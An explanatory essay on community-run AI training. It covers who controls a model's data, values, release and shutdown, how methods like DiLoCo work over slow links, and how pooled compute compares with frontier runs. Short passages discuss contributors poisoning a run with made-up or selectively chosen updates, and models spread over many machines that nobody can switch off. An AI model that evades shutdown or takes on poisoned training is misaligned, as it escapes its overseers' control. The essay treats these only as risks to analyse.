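# Community-run AI training and who shapes a model's values and capabilities

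## What community-run training is and which decisions shape a model

In community-run training, many independent people or firms make an AI model together by supplying computers, labour or data. For most well-known models, one company chooses the data, owns or rents the data centre, teaches the model how to behave and decides who may use it. Researchers have tried for several years to spread that work across volunteers, and since about 2024 a group of start-ups has pursued the same idea with investors' money, about $145 million by one estimate from mid-2025. They are motivated partly by cost, since few organisations can afford a large data centre, and partly by concern about who influences AI models.

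Alexander Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, illustrates that worry with a hypothetical in which schools at most levels adopt AI tutors. A tutor's help with integration by parts hardly depends on anyone's outlook, but its answer to how an oligopoly forms and whether oligopolies are bad does. In ordinary schooling, many competing sources and people shape a student's view of such things. If a small number of models run nearly all the tutors, the people who design those models will influence how students see the world, and outsiders will not be able to inspect the design.

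Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that builds systems for community-run training, and he proposes such training as a remedy because its data and set-up would be public. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* argues more bluntly that concentrated development almost guarantees that AI systems will follow "a closed entity's vision" of alignment, which means fitting a model's behaviour to chosen values. Both companies have a product to promote, and neither argument explains how people would gain a say in how a model is trained. A teacher, for example, could read the list of training data without having had any say in it. Whether community-run training gives anyone that say depends on which parts of the work the community takes over.

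### How a model comes to be

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and many attitudes. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's judgments of which answer is better, or on tasks that a program can score. Much of a model's manner, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage. Finally, developers decide what to release. They can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter (open weights), or keep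 the weights and sell access over the internet.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a community-run model pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. After the open run, the team post-trained the model offline on another 14.8 billion tokens, little more than one per cent as many, and then published the weights under the permissive Apache licence. A community can therefore do nearly all the computing for a model without taking part in post-training, which teaches the model how to answer.

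### Distributed and decentralised training

Large companies also train models across several sites, and writers often use the same words for this as for community projects. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* uses "decentralized" both for one company's linked data centres and for thousands of small parties pooling their machines. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* uses "distributed" for a project that pools machines.

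Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, proposed distinguishing the two terms. They use "distributed training" for training that one central entity coordinates across physically distant pools of computers. Companies do this because a single site can rarely get enough electricity for the largest runs. "Decentralised training" uses computers that a community provides, without a central coordinator. Both rely on methods that let distant machines exchange results far less often than machines in one building do. But they raise different questions about control, so Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to stop conflating them.

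They also sort training runs along two axes, the number of parties that contribute computers and the number of places where the computers stand:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | No known example | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

The grid is useful, but it leaves out the coordinator, which is central to the definition. Although INTELLECT-1 had many parties in many places, Lidin and colleagues point out that it was a permissioned run, open only to approved participants and never larger than 14 nodes (a node is one contributor's machine or group of machines). Kryś and colleagues explain that such a network can still have a centre if a single server combines everyone's work, or if an organisation assigns the tasks and monitors the machines. They wrote in 2025 that no protocol was yet fully decentralised.

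A year later, that still held for one of the most ambitious attempts. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster of machines, but they later concede that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Their goal is a protocol without central orchestration. "Decentralised" mostly describes an aim that projects only partly meet, so the safer umbrella term is "community-run", which leaves open whether a coordinator exists.

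### What a community can supply

Counting computers also misses some of the largest collaborations. More than 1,000 volunteer developers pooled their labour for a year on the language model BLOOM, but its training ran in France with government support (Willison, 2023), on a single publicly funded supercomputer. BLOOM would therefore sit beside Grok 3 on the grid above.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) documents a project in which volunteers wrote sample conversations for post-training and judged each other's answers by voting them up or down. The organisers set the guidelines, banned people who pasted in text from ChatGPT and deleted their contributions.

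People could also pool data, though this is so far mostly a prospect. Kryś and colleagues point to conversations, car telemetry and camera recordings that their owners hesitate to give to an AI company. Some training methods leave such data where it is and send out only the results of training. Owners can affect what the model learns by taking part this way, and they can also refuse.

What people contribute affects what they can influence. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes training a Bengali model on volunteers' computers. The organisers kept the list of approved participants and handed out the program that everyone ran, so volunteers who supplied only a graphics chip had nothing to decide. Before the run, however, the organisers asked Bengali speakers to check how the software cleaned up text and split it into sentences,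 so their knowledge of the language went into the model's design.

Five projects recur in what follows:

- BLOOM (2022) is a model for 46 languages. The company Hugging Face coordinated it and the French government paid for it.
- INTELLECT-1 (2024), from the start-up Prime Intellect, has 10 billion weights and used computers on several continents.
- Covenant-72B (2026) has 72 billion weights and came out of a permissionless run, one that anybody could join by following the protocol.
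- Agora (2026) is Pluralis Research's training system, in which each contributor's machine holds only a slice of the model. Its main run, Pluralis-8B, drew on 330 contributor nodes over 40 days, and a further run listed in Pluralis' *What is Agora?* followed in September.
- CrowdGPT (2026) is a much smaller effort. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, a model of about 657 million weights, went online with random starting values for participants to train.

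The community's share of such a run varies a good deal. A dashboard snapshot from early in the Pluralis-8B run shows Pluralis itself operating 92 per cent of the computing power and contributors 8 per cent. The snapshot was taken with 61 nodes connected and cannot represent all 40 days. Still, the number of contributors is a poor guide to their share of the work.

### The decisions that shape a model

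Six decisions settle most of what a finished model can do and what it values, and who can alter it later.

- The recipe is the choice of data, model design, training objective and settings. It limits what the model can learn. CrowdGPT had fixed the number of layers, the vocabulary and the starting weights before the crowd's training began.
- Value training is the part of post-training that sets how the model should behave. Someone picks the examples, or picks the people whose judgments count.
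- Acceptance of contributions matters wherever strangers take part. Each node proposes an update, a change to the weights, and some person or program has to choose which updates enter the shared model. In Covenant-72B a validator scored them and selected each round's contributors, so the right to join did not include a right to have one's work used.
- The rules of the network cover who may join, what software they run, how rewards flow and how any of this can change. Agora has a gatekeeper program, the Authorizer, which admits machines and assigns them their slice of the model.
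- Release determines who gets the weights, if anyone does, and under what licence.
- Shutdown is the question of who can halt the training or switch off the finished model. Long regards this as the main danger of his own proposal, because a model spread over many machines keeps running for as long as enough of them stay online.

The recipe and the value training most directly affect the student who asks about oligopolies. The other four decisions affect the student indirectly. They influence whether a stranger can secretly change the tutor, whose interests the network serves, whether a school that dislikes the answers can retrain its copy, and whether anybody can withdraw a tutor that does harm. Lending a graphics card to the training run does not by itself give a person a say in any of the six decisions.

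### Three kinds of influence

Influence over these decisions takes more than one form. The most obvious is the authority to make them, which a coordinator has if it picks the data and contributors would have if they had a binding vote.

People without authority may still have the power to block or withdraw. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020), an early proposal for training on volunteers' computers, predicted that this power would influence which research gets done. It expected projects on game-playing or pandemics to attract more volunteers than one on soil science, and the researcher's personality to matter too. The paper compares this "crowdsourcing bias" with the existing bias towards research that attracts funding.

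Covenant-72B gives some idea of how much contributors can affect a run by leaving after it has begun. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more participants active than each round needed, so a replacement was ready for anyone who dropped out and a single departure had little effect. When overall participation was lower than planned, the team extended the training schedule until the model had been trained on the intended amount of text, so the shortfall changed the timetable but not the aim of the run.

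Freedom to copy and change a model is different again, because it begins once the model is finished and needs nobody's agreement. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing the company's image generator by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam, so they should be able to build the technology for themselves. Stability AI itself made the decision to let others alter its model. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), who report Mostaque's remark in *Democratising AI*, observe that his case for openness leaves aside who should make such an important decision.

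A project may have to trade one of these kinds of influence for another. Long favours unextractable models, which are split among nodes so that no participant can assemble a full working copy. He argues that if anyone could take the model and run it more cheaply elsewhere, contributors would earn nothing and would not join. With such a model, every later change would have to go through the network's shared governance, which he thinks keeps a lone actor from removing the safeguards. It would also keep a dissatisfied minority from leaving with a copy and training it as they prefer. In exchange, they get an unequal share of authority, since Long accepts that those with more computing power "still exert more influence".

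### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Supporters of community-run training often say that it "democratises" AI, a term that even researchers use loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a survey of how papers on language technology and machine learning use the term, found that 75 per cent did not state the goal of democratisation and 59 per cent did not state how it would be achieved. The goals that papers did state were mainly wider access and use.

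Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of democratising AI. Democratising use makes AI tools easier for many people to get and use. Democratising development lets more people help design and build them, as BLOOM did. Democratising profits spreads the money that AI earns. Prime Intellect, for example, promises that people who contribute computing, capital or code will share in the ownership and benefits of the models. Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about AI, including whether a system should exist and who may have it.

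A project can achieve one of these without another. Inference Cooperative sells its members access to existing models, with dues from $5 a month, and gives each member a vote on how the cooperative runs and which models it offers. Members share use and some governance, but they don't help develop a model. CrowdGPT is closer to the reverse, since it invites anyone to help train a model whose design the project has already settled.

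The meanings can also conflict. Software that finds new medicines can also find new poisons, and an informed public might well vote to restrict it. Democratic governance would then reduce access and open development. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, and that wider access is good only where the people it affects would want it. They suggest using a plainer phrase, such as "broad accessibility", for mere availability.

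Seger and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a participatory process select themselves, which gives the outcome only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. The same problem applies to votes by contributors to a training run, who also select themselves and need suitable hardware. Anyone could join Covenant-72B, but participants were expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips each. Even if such a group voted on every decision in the run, the students in Long's example would have no vote.

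Seger and colleagues think panels drawn by lot from the affected population and informed by experts have a stronger claim to legitimacy. A conventional company can run such panels, and they don't require pooled computers. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) count Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which drew on public input for the principles behind a model's behaviour, as first steps towards democratic control. Both companies continued to build their models themselves.

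## How one model is trained on many people's computers

A language model learns through a long series of small corrections. The computer runs the model on a batch of text to predict each next piece, then works out which way to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. These directions, one number per weight, are called the gradient. The computer uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly, then moves on to the next batch.

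Developers speed up training by copying the model onto many machines and giving each machine its own part of the batch. The copies stay identical only if the machines average their gradients before every correction to the weights, which in a data centre can mean more than once a second. For a model with 10 billion weights, the machines must average 10 billion numbers each time. Data centres can do this because dedicated links connect their machines at up to 3.2 terabits per second. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the links between INTELLECT-1's contributors ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, roughly a thousand times slower.

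Home connections are even slower. Epoch AI assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second and calculates that ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years. It would need about 235,000 exchanges, each taking eight days.

The obvious remedy is to exchange results less often. Kryś and colleagues imagine a machine that needs 4 seconds to process a batch and 60 seconds to exchange results. It spends 6.25 per cent of its time computing if it exchanges after every batch, and over 97 per cent if it exchanges after every 500. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and simple ways of combining diverged copies produce much worse models.

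### DiLoCo step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, offered a way round this that most community-run projects have since adopted or adapted. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". One round goes as follows:

1. Each of the $k$ nodes copies the shared weights, $\theta^{(t-1)}$.
2. Node $i$ trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data and ends with slightly different weights, $\theta_i^{(t)}$.
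3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference. This is its update.
4. The network averages the updates:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

5. An "outer step" applies the average to the shared weights, and the next round begins. In its plainest form, with $\alpha$ setting how far to move, the step is

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\Delta^{(t)}$$

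Suppose one weight is 0.50, and two nodes finish their solo training with 0.46 and 0.52. The differences are 0.04 and −0.02, which average 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, the shared weight becomes 0.49, halfway between the two nodes' values.

Douillard and colleagues got poor results from this plain version and better ones from Nesterov momentum, which also uses the direction of earlier rounds. In its usual form, it keeps a running total $m^{(t)} = \mu m^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}$ and moves the weights by $\alpha(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu m^{(t)})$. Douillard's team settled on $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\mu = 0.9$. The Covenant-72B team later used the plain step with $\alpha = 1$, and reduced it to 0.65 late in the run when progress levelled off.

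In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Ordinary training, with the same amount of computation but an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Running eight times as many training steps in sequence reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Raising the number of steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent, and losing half of all updates at random increased it by at most 2.1 per cent.

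These were small models, none above 400 million weights, and the benefit of extra nodes shrank beyond eight. INTELLECT-1 was a much larger test.

### INTELLECT-1's rhythm

Prime Intellect and its partners used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1's 10 billion weights on a trillion text tokens in 42 days. They chose a cautious $H$ of 100, and those 100 steps took about 38 minutes on a node with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

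The exchange that followed took a median of 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when the network also included Asia. Epoch AI describes each cycle as 38 minutes of computing and 7 of synchronising, although the worldwide median for synchronising is closer to 8. Even with nodes worldwide, the machines spent 83 per cent of their time computing.

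The nodes exchanged updates in a ring, each passing pieces to its neighbour until every piece had gone around the ring. Because a ring is only as fast as its slowest link, the software kept measuring the connections and reordered the nodes to avoid the slowest ones. When a new node joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current weights from one of them. The software removed any node that sent no signal for six seconds.

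### Making the updates smaller

Exchanging updates less often reduces their number but not their size. A 10-billion-weight model with 8 bits per weight produces an update of 80 gigabits, which takes about 22 minutes to send at 60 megabits per second. A ring exchange sends roughly twice that volume over each link, so a home contributor would spend about 44 minutes sending for every 38 minutes of computing. INTELLECT-1 avoided this because its contributors had far better connections than a household. At 500 megabits per second, the same 80 gigabits take under three minutes to send.

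Training software normally stores each number in an update in 32 bits. INTELLECT-1's software sorted the values into 256 bins and sent only the 8-bit bin numbers, which made each update four times smaller. The computers also exchanged updates 100 times less often than usual. Together, these changes cut total traffic by a factor of 400.

A node can also send only the largest changes. In Covenant-72B, the software divided most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each. Every one of those took 2 bits for its value and 12 to identify the weight, which comes to 896 bits per block against 131,072 for the full version. Lidin and colleagues report the resulting compression as "more than 146×". Applied to a 10-billion-weight model, the three methods compare like this:

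| Form of the update | Bits per weight | Size | One upload at 60 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 32 | 40 GB | 89 minutes |
| 8-bit values, as in INTELLECT-1 | 8 | 10 GB | 22 minutes |
| Largest changes only, as in Covenant-72B | 0.22 | 0.27 GB | 36 seconds |

Throwing away 98 per cent of the changes would do lasting damage if the same small ones lost out every time. Each node therefore keeps a record of what it has not sent and adds it to its next update. If $e$ is that record, $\Delta$ the new update and $C$ the compression, the node sends $C(\beta e + \Delta)$ and keeps

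$$e_{\text{new}} = \beta e + \Delta - C(\beta e + \Delta)$$

Engineers call this error feedback. Lidin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.95, so leftovers fade by 5 per cent a round. A small change that recurs in every round can still build up to almost twenty times its size, though it will usually be sent before then.

Other variants change when data is sent. Nous Research's DeMo exchanges data at every step but prioritizes large changes and lets small ones accumulate. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the original method, sends different parts of the model in turn while training continues, so the machines spend less time waiting.

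### Splitting the model's layers

All these methods require every node to hold the whole model, which rules out most privately owned computers. The usual training software stores two numbers for each weight in addition to the weight itself. At 32 bits per number, a model with 10 billion weights needs 120 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. For Agora, Pluralis gave each node only a slice of the model, so it could accept contributors with a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

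The model is split by layer, and each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. In SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, each node holds only a few consecutive layers. It receives numbers from a node holding the previous layers, runs its own layers on them and passes the result on. The corrections travel back along the same route.

Here the machines send a different kind of data, the numbers passed between layers, and must send it over the internet for every batch. This is less of a problem for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles this data but quadruples the computation within the layers, so each machine has proportionally more time to send its results.

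At the size of Pluralis-8B, the traffic was still far too heavy. Avraham and colleagues divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Each sequence of 4,096 text tokens would have required sending 671 megabits across every boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds on the slowest connection they allowed. They reduced this about a hundredfold with a technique that Pluralis had developed for its earlier Protocol Models. It restricts the form of every layer's results so that each list of 5,120 numbers can be computed from about 51. The sending node transmits only the shorter list, and the receiving node rebuilds the full one without loss. The restriction is permanent, and it leaves Pluralis-8B with 8.6 billion adjustable weights instead of the roughly 12 billion it would otherwise have.

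Several nodes held copies of the same stage. The system averaged a rotating 5 per cent of their weights in the background every 20 steps to keep the copies from drifting apart. Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages and did all the averaging, while contributors could host only the five stages in between.

### Why reinforcement learning suits slow links

Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Contributors' computers can generate these attempts without exchanging gradients. Each computer downloads the current weights, generates attempts, and sends back the text and scores, which are far smaller than an update to billions of weights.

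Kryś and colleagues put the ratio at up to 1,000 runs of the model for each correction of its weights, compared with one in pretraining. This overstates the difference in computing, because a model has to run once for every token it writes. Epoch AI notes that the balance of arithmetic operations is the same as in pretraining, but memory constraints make writing slow, so it takes up most of the machine time. The machines can also use weights that are two to five corrections out of date, which leaves time for slow downloads to finish. Because running a model needs less memory than training it, a single well-equipped desktop computer can run very large models. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that worked this way.

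### Honest computing carries no preferences

Suppose a trade union and an investment bank both lend machines to a training run, and the training text includes essays for and against oligopolies. The bank's machines do not pull the model towards the bank's view if they follow the training recipe on data that the coordinator assigns at random.

Let $g(\theta, D)$ be the update that the recipe produces from starting weights $\theta$ and data $D$. The coordinator draws each node's data $D_i$ at random from one common pool, whoever owns the node. Every honest node then has the same expected update, which we can write as $\bar{u}(\theta)$:

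$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(\theta, D_i)\right] = \bar{u}(\theta) \quad \text{for every node } i$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the owner. Now let the nodes count unequally, with shares $w_i$ that add up to one, perhaps because some machines are faster. The expected average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\right] = \sum_i w_i\,\bar{u}(\theta) = \bar{u}(\theta)$$

The expected update does not depend on how much of the computing each participant supplies. It is the same whether the bank or the union supplies nine tenths. Extra machines make the average less noisy without changing its expected direction.

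This covers a single round. Because training is not linear, equal average updates in each round would not be enough to extend this to the whole run, but the match goes beyond averages. If every owner were replaced by someone with the opposite opinions, and the machines and their schedule stayed the same, each node would still draw its data from the same pool and run the same program, so every possible update would be exactly as likely as before. The same would then be true of the weights that begin the next round, and of each later round up to the finished model. A different shuffle of the data would give a slightly different model, but nobody's opinions affect the shuffle. The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, provided that the tasks come at random from a common pool and every owner honestly runs the same scoring program.

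In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues divided the text among nodes at random, and the nodes' updates closely resembled one another. The updates differed much more when the researchers sorted the text into clusters of similar documents and gave each node one cluster.

Real runs come fairly close to the assumption. The INTELLECT-1 team shuffled its data before the nodes read it. Pluralis split its text into 10,080 shuffled portions and assigned them to separate programs that fed the pipeline. A contributor's graphics card in a middle stage received only lists of numbers from the layers before it, so its owner could not choose the text or easily read it.

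Contributors affect how capable the model becomes. In the DiLoCo experiments, quality depended on the total amount of computing and hardly at all on when it was supplied. The INTELLECT-1 team chose a training schedule that let it adjust the amount of training text to the number of machines people offered. A large enough group of contributors can therefore make a model better or worse at everything the training recipe covers without changing what it covers.

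### When the argument fails

The derivation rests on random data, an honest recipe and machines whose owners make no demands. Each of these can fail.

If contributors choose their own data, node $i$ has its own expected update, $\bar{u}_i(\theta)$, and moves the average by

$$w_i\left(\bar{u}_i(\theta) - \bar{u}(\theta)\right)$$

Here the share $w_i$ no longer drops out. A contributor's influence is its share of the run multiplied by how far its data would pull the model away from the common pool. One of 14 equal nodes has a share of about 7 per cent. A bank that supplies its own library and half the machines has a great deal of influence.

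It is hard to say how much of this pull survives in a finished model. Douillard and colleagues found that sorted and random data gave almost the same final perplexity, 15.02 and 15.08. Kryś and colleagues take such robustness as a good sign for training on private data, but it is weak evidence about values. The clusters together still contained the same text, and two models can predict text equally well on average while giving different answers about oligopolies.

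A contributor can also depart from the recipe, for example by training towards a different goal or sending a made-up update. This lets the contributor choose how its update changes the model, and the honest nodes' updates dilute the effect only if the network limits how large each update can be.

In the last failure, owners change the recipe without sending any false updates. The derivation takes the recipe as given, but if a run can't do without certain owners' machines, those owners can refuse to take part until the coordinator changes the recipe. The bank might demand a different selection of essays, and its machines would then compute correct updates from data it had influenced.

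A subtler version is possible when contributors can read their assigned text. A contributor could train exactly as instructed but submit the update only if they approved of the text. Every update in the average would be genuine, but the text used to produce them would no longer be a random sample. Covenant-72B's participants could have done this because they downloaded their text in advance, though they would presumably have lost rewards by skipping rounds.

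How much pressure owners can exert depends on how easily a run can replace them. INTELLECT-1 once lost four of its twelve active nodes at once, and the team chose to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. When a large group of contributors left Pluralis-8B at once, about two thirds of the way through, the model's error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without any intervention. Pluralis was well placed to absorb such losses because it had its own machines in every stage and more volunteers than it could use. It admitted about 60 contributors at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of those never got in.

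## Whether pooled computers can produce models that rival those of the large companies

Supporters of community-run training hope to challenge the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, by pooling machines like those offered to Pluralis. Long expects the cost of training to leave a handful of corporations and states in charge of models that everyone else depends on. He argues that if many small owners pooled their machines, they could train models just as good, and people would use those instead. If the members also shared control of the pool, no single company would decide, for example, how an AI tutor explains oligopolies.

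Shared control depends on who runs the network, and it would matter little if models trained on pooled computers were too weak to compete or hardly anyone used them.

Long also expects pooling to ease the race between developers, in which each company takes risks with safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. He argues that once the combined computing of many contributors exceeds any one company's, everyone will see that cooperation gives better results, and the pressure to compete will fade. This argument depends even more heavily on scale, because a pool that trails the companies gives them no reason to slow down. Even a leading pool could have rivals, since Pluralis, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI (the company behind Covenant-72B) already run separate projects. Contributors whose income depends on a model's success also have a reason to hurry.

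### How far behind the largest runs are

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of text tokens and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and four more to work out the corrections. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights and a trillion text tokens, comes to

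$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest community-run pretraining runs used between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. That ratio matches the top of the range and implies that Grok 4, a frontier model, used roughly $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. INTELLECT-1, at the bottom of the range, used closer to 10,000 times less compute than Grok 4.

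The community runs have grown much faster, though. By Epoch AI's count, they became 600,000 times larger after 2020, or about 20 times larger each year, while frontier runs recently grew fivefold a year. If both trends held, the time $t$ needed to close a thousandfold gap would be

$$1{,}000 \times 5^{t} = 20^{t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln 4} \approx 5.0\ \text{years}$$

Epoch AI puts the time needed to close the gap at five and a half years. At the same growth rates, that implies a gap of $4^{5.5}$, or about 2,000 times, so the figure of 1,000 is probably rounded. Consilience 40B, a Nous Research model with 40 billion weights, also fits a gap of that size. Training it on 1.2 trillion text tokens works out at $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 2,000 times below the implied frontier.

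Pooled training would catch up at the end of 2030 if it takes five years, and in the middle of 2031 if it takes five and a half. Both dates depend on the growth rate. If the 600,000-fold increase took five full years, growth was 14-fold a year rather than 20-fold, and catching up would take about six and a half years.

Covenant-72B, at $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in March 2026, was close to the faster trend. Staying on that trend would have required a run of about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by October. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, used only $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, partly because Pluralis restricted contributors to consumer-class graphics cards to test its system under difficult conditions.

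### How much computing a pool could attract

Slow connections need not prevent much larger runs. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would let a network like INTELLECT-1's train a model eight times larger over the same links. Since developers normally increase the training text in step with the model, that means 64 times as much computing. Sending data while the machines compute could allow another fourfold increase in computing. Together, these steps would allow a run of about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, one-fortieth of the frontier in late 2025, but Covenant-72B has already used much heavier compression than the calculation assumes.

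Finding enough machines is harder. Epoch AI estimated that the network training Covenant-72B ran at $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Lidin and colleagues later published figures that imply a larger gap. Twenty participants processed about 236 million text tokens in each 21-minute round, which works out to $8 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

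The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins for medical research. Epoch AI uses a figure of $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second for its brief peak in 2020, during a surge of interest in the coronavirus. A training network of that size could perform about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Long puts Folding@home's peak at half the figure Epoch AI uses, even though more than two million devices took part. He concludes that donated computing alone will never match what the companies have.

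Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, proposes paying contributors, as the Bitcoin network pays the owners of machines that process its transactions. He estimates that those machines drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full power, about one seventieth as much. He therefore argues that a network with suitable rewards could train the best models, provided that larger models continue to be better.

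Measuring the Bitcoin network by its electricity use overstates how large it would be as a training network. Mining machines can't do the arithmetic that training needs, so a pool would need AI chips, which cost far more per watt. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a gigawatt of mining capacity costs about $2 billion. All of Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre. That could still support a training run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, enough to train a frontier model in late 2025. But a pool of that size would match one very large site, not exceed every company's computing many times over.

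Bitcoin shows that payment can attract equipment on this scale, but mining suits scattered machines unusually well. Each miner can work almost alone and collect a reward as soon as the network accepts a result. Machines in a training run must keep exchanging updates, and the value of each contributor's share depends on whether anyone will pay to use the finished model.

A pool could also use AI chips that people already own. Nous Research argues that enormous amounts of computing power sit idle. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips worldwide, and the largest data centre has less than 2 per cent of them. But the count includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and much of the total belongs to the large companies that the pool would compete with.

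Epoch AI concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons that community runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. But if they grew 20-fold a year, they would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. The estimate of three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap with the frontier narrows. In 2.8 years the frontier would also grow nearly a hundredfold, so even a pool on Bitcoin's scale would still be about 20 times behind.

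Epoch AI concludes that community runs are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade. The calculation above suggests that even this may overstate the pools' chances. The conclusion could prove wrong if frontier growth slowed sharply, for example because companies ran short of money or electricity, while contributors kept joining.

### What Covenant-72B achieved

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a pool can train a good model of a given size. Each round had an average of 16.9 participants and a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy for 94.5 per cent of the time. The chips used to train INTELLECT-1, a model one seventh the size, were busy for a smaller share of the time.

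Lidin and colleagues compared the base model with K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, both trained in conventional data centres. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their seven tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and MMLU of exam questions in many subjects. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage, and in WinoGrande it identifies whom or what an ambiguous word refers to.

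| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it trained | Internet | Data centre | Data centre | Internet | Internet |
| Weights | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Text tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| FLOP (6 × weights × tokens) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ |
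| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It used slightly less computing than K2 and a little over half as much as LLaMA-2-70B. It beat earlier community runs by a wider margin. On MMLU, Consilience 40B scored about the same as random guessing, which gets 25 per cent, and INTELLECT-1 scored only a little higher.

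These results should not all be credited to the training method, because Covenant-72B also learned from a different collection of text. In the last part of pretraining, the team switched to higher-quality material, about a quarter of which was examples of people giving instructions. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled and attribute the lower scores mainly to differences in data and recipe, but the same differences could explain the higher scores. A fair test would train the same model on the same text in a data centre.

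The finished chat model had mixed results. On one test it followed instructions correctly 64.7 per cent of the time, against 45.5 for K2's chat version and 40.7 for LLaMA-2's. On school arithmetic problems it scored 63.9, between LLaMA-2's 52.2 and K2's 79.0. It scored lowest of the three on two reasoning tests. The team did the post-training itself, so the chat scores are weaker evidence of what a pool can do.

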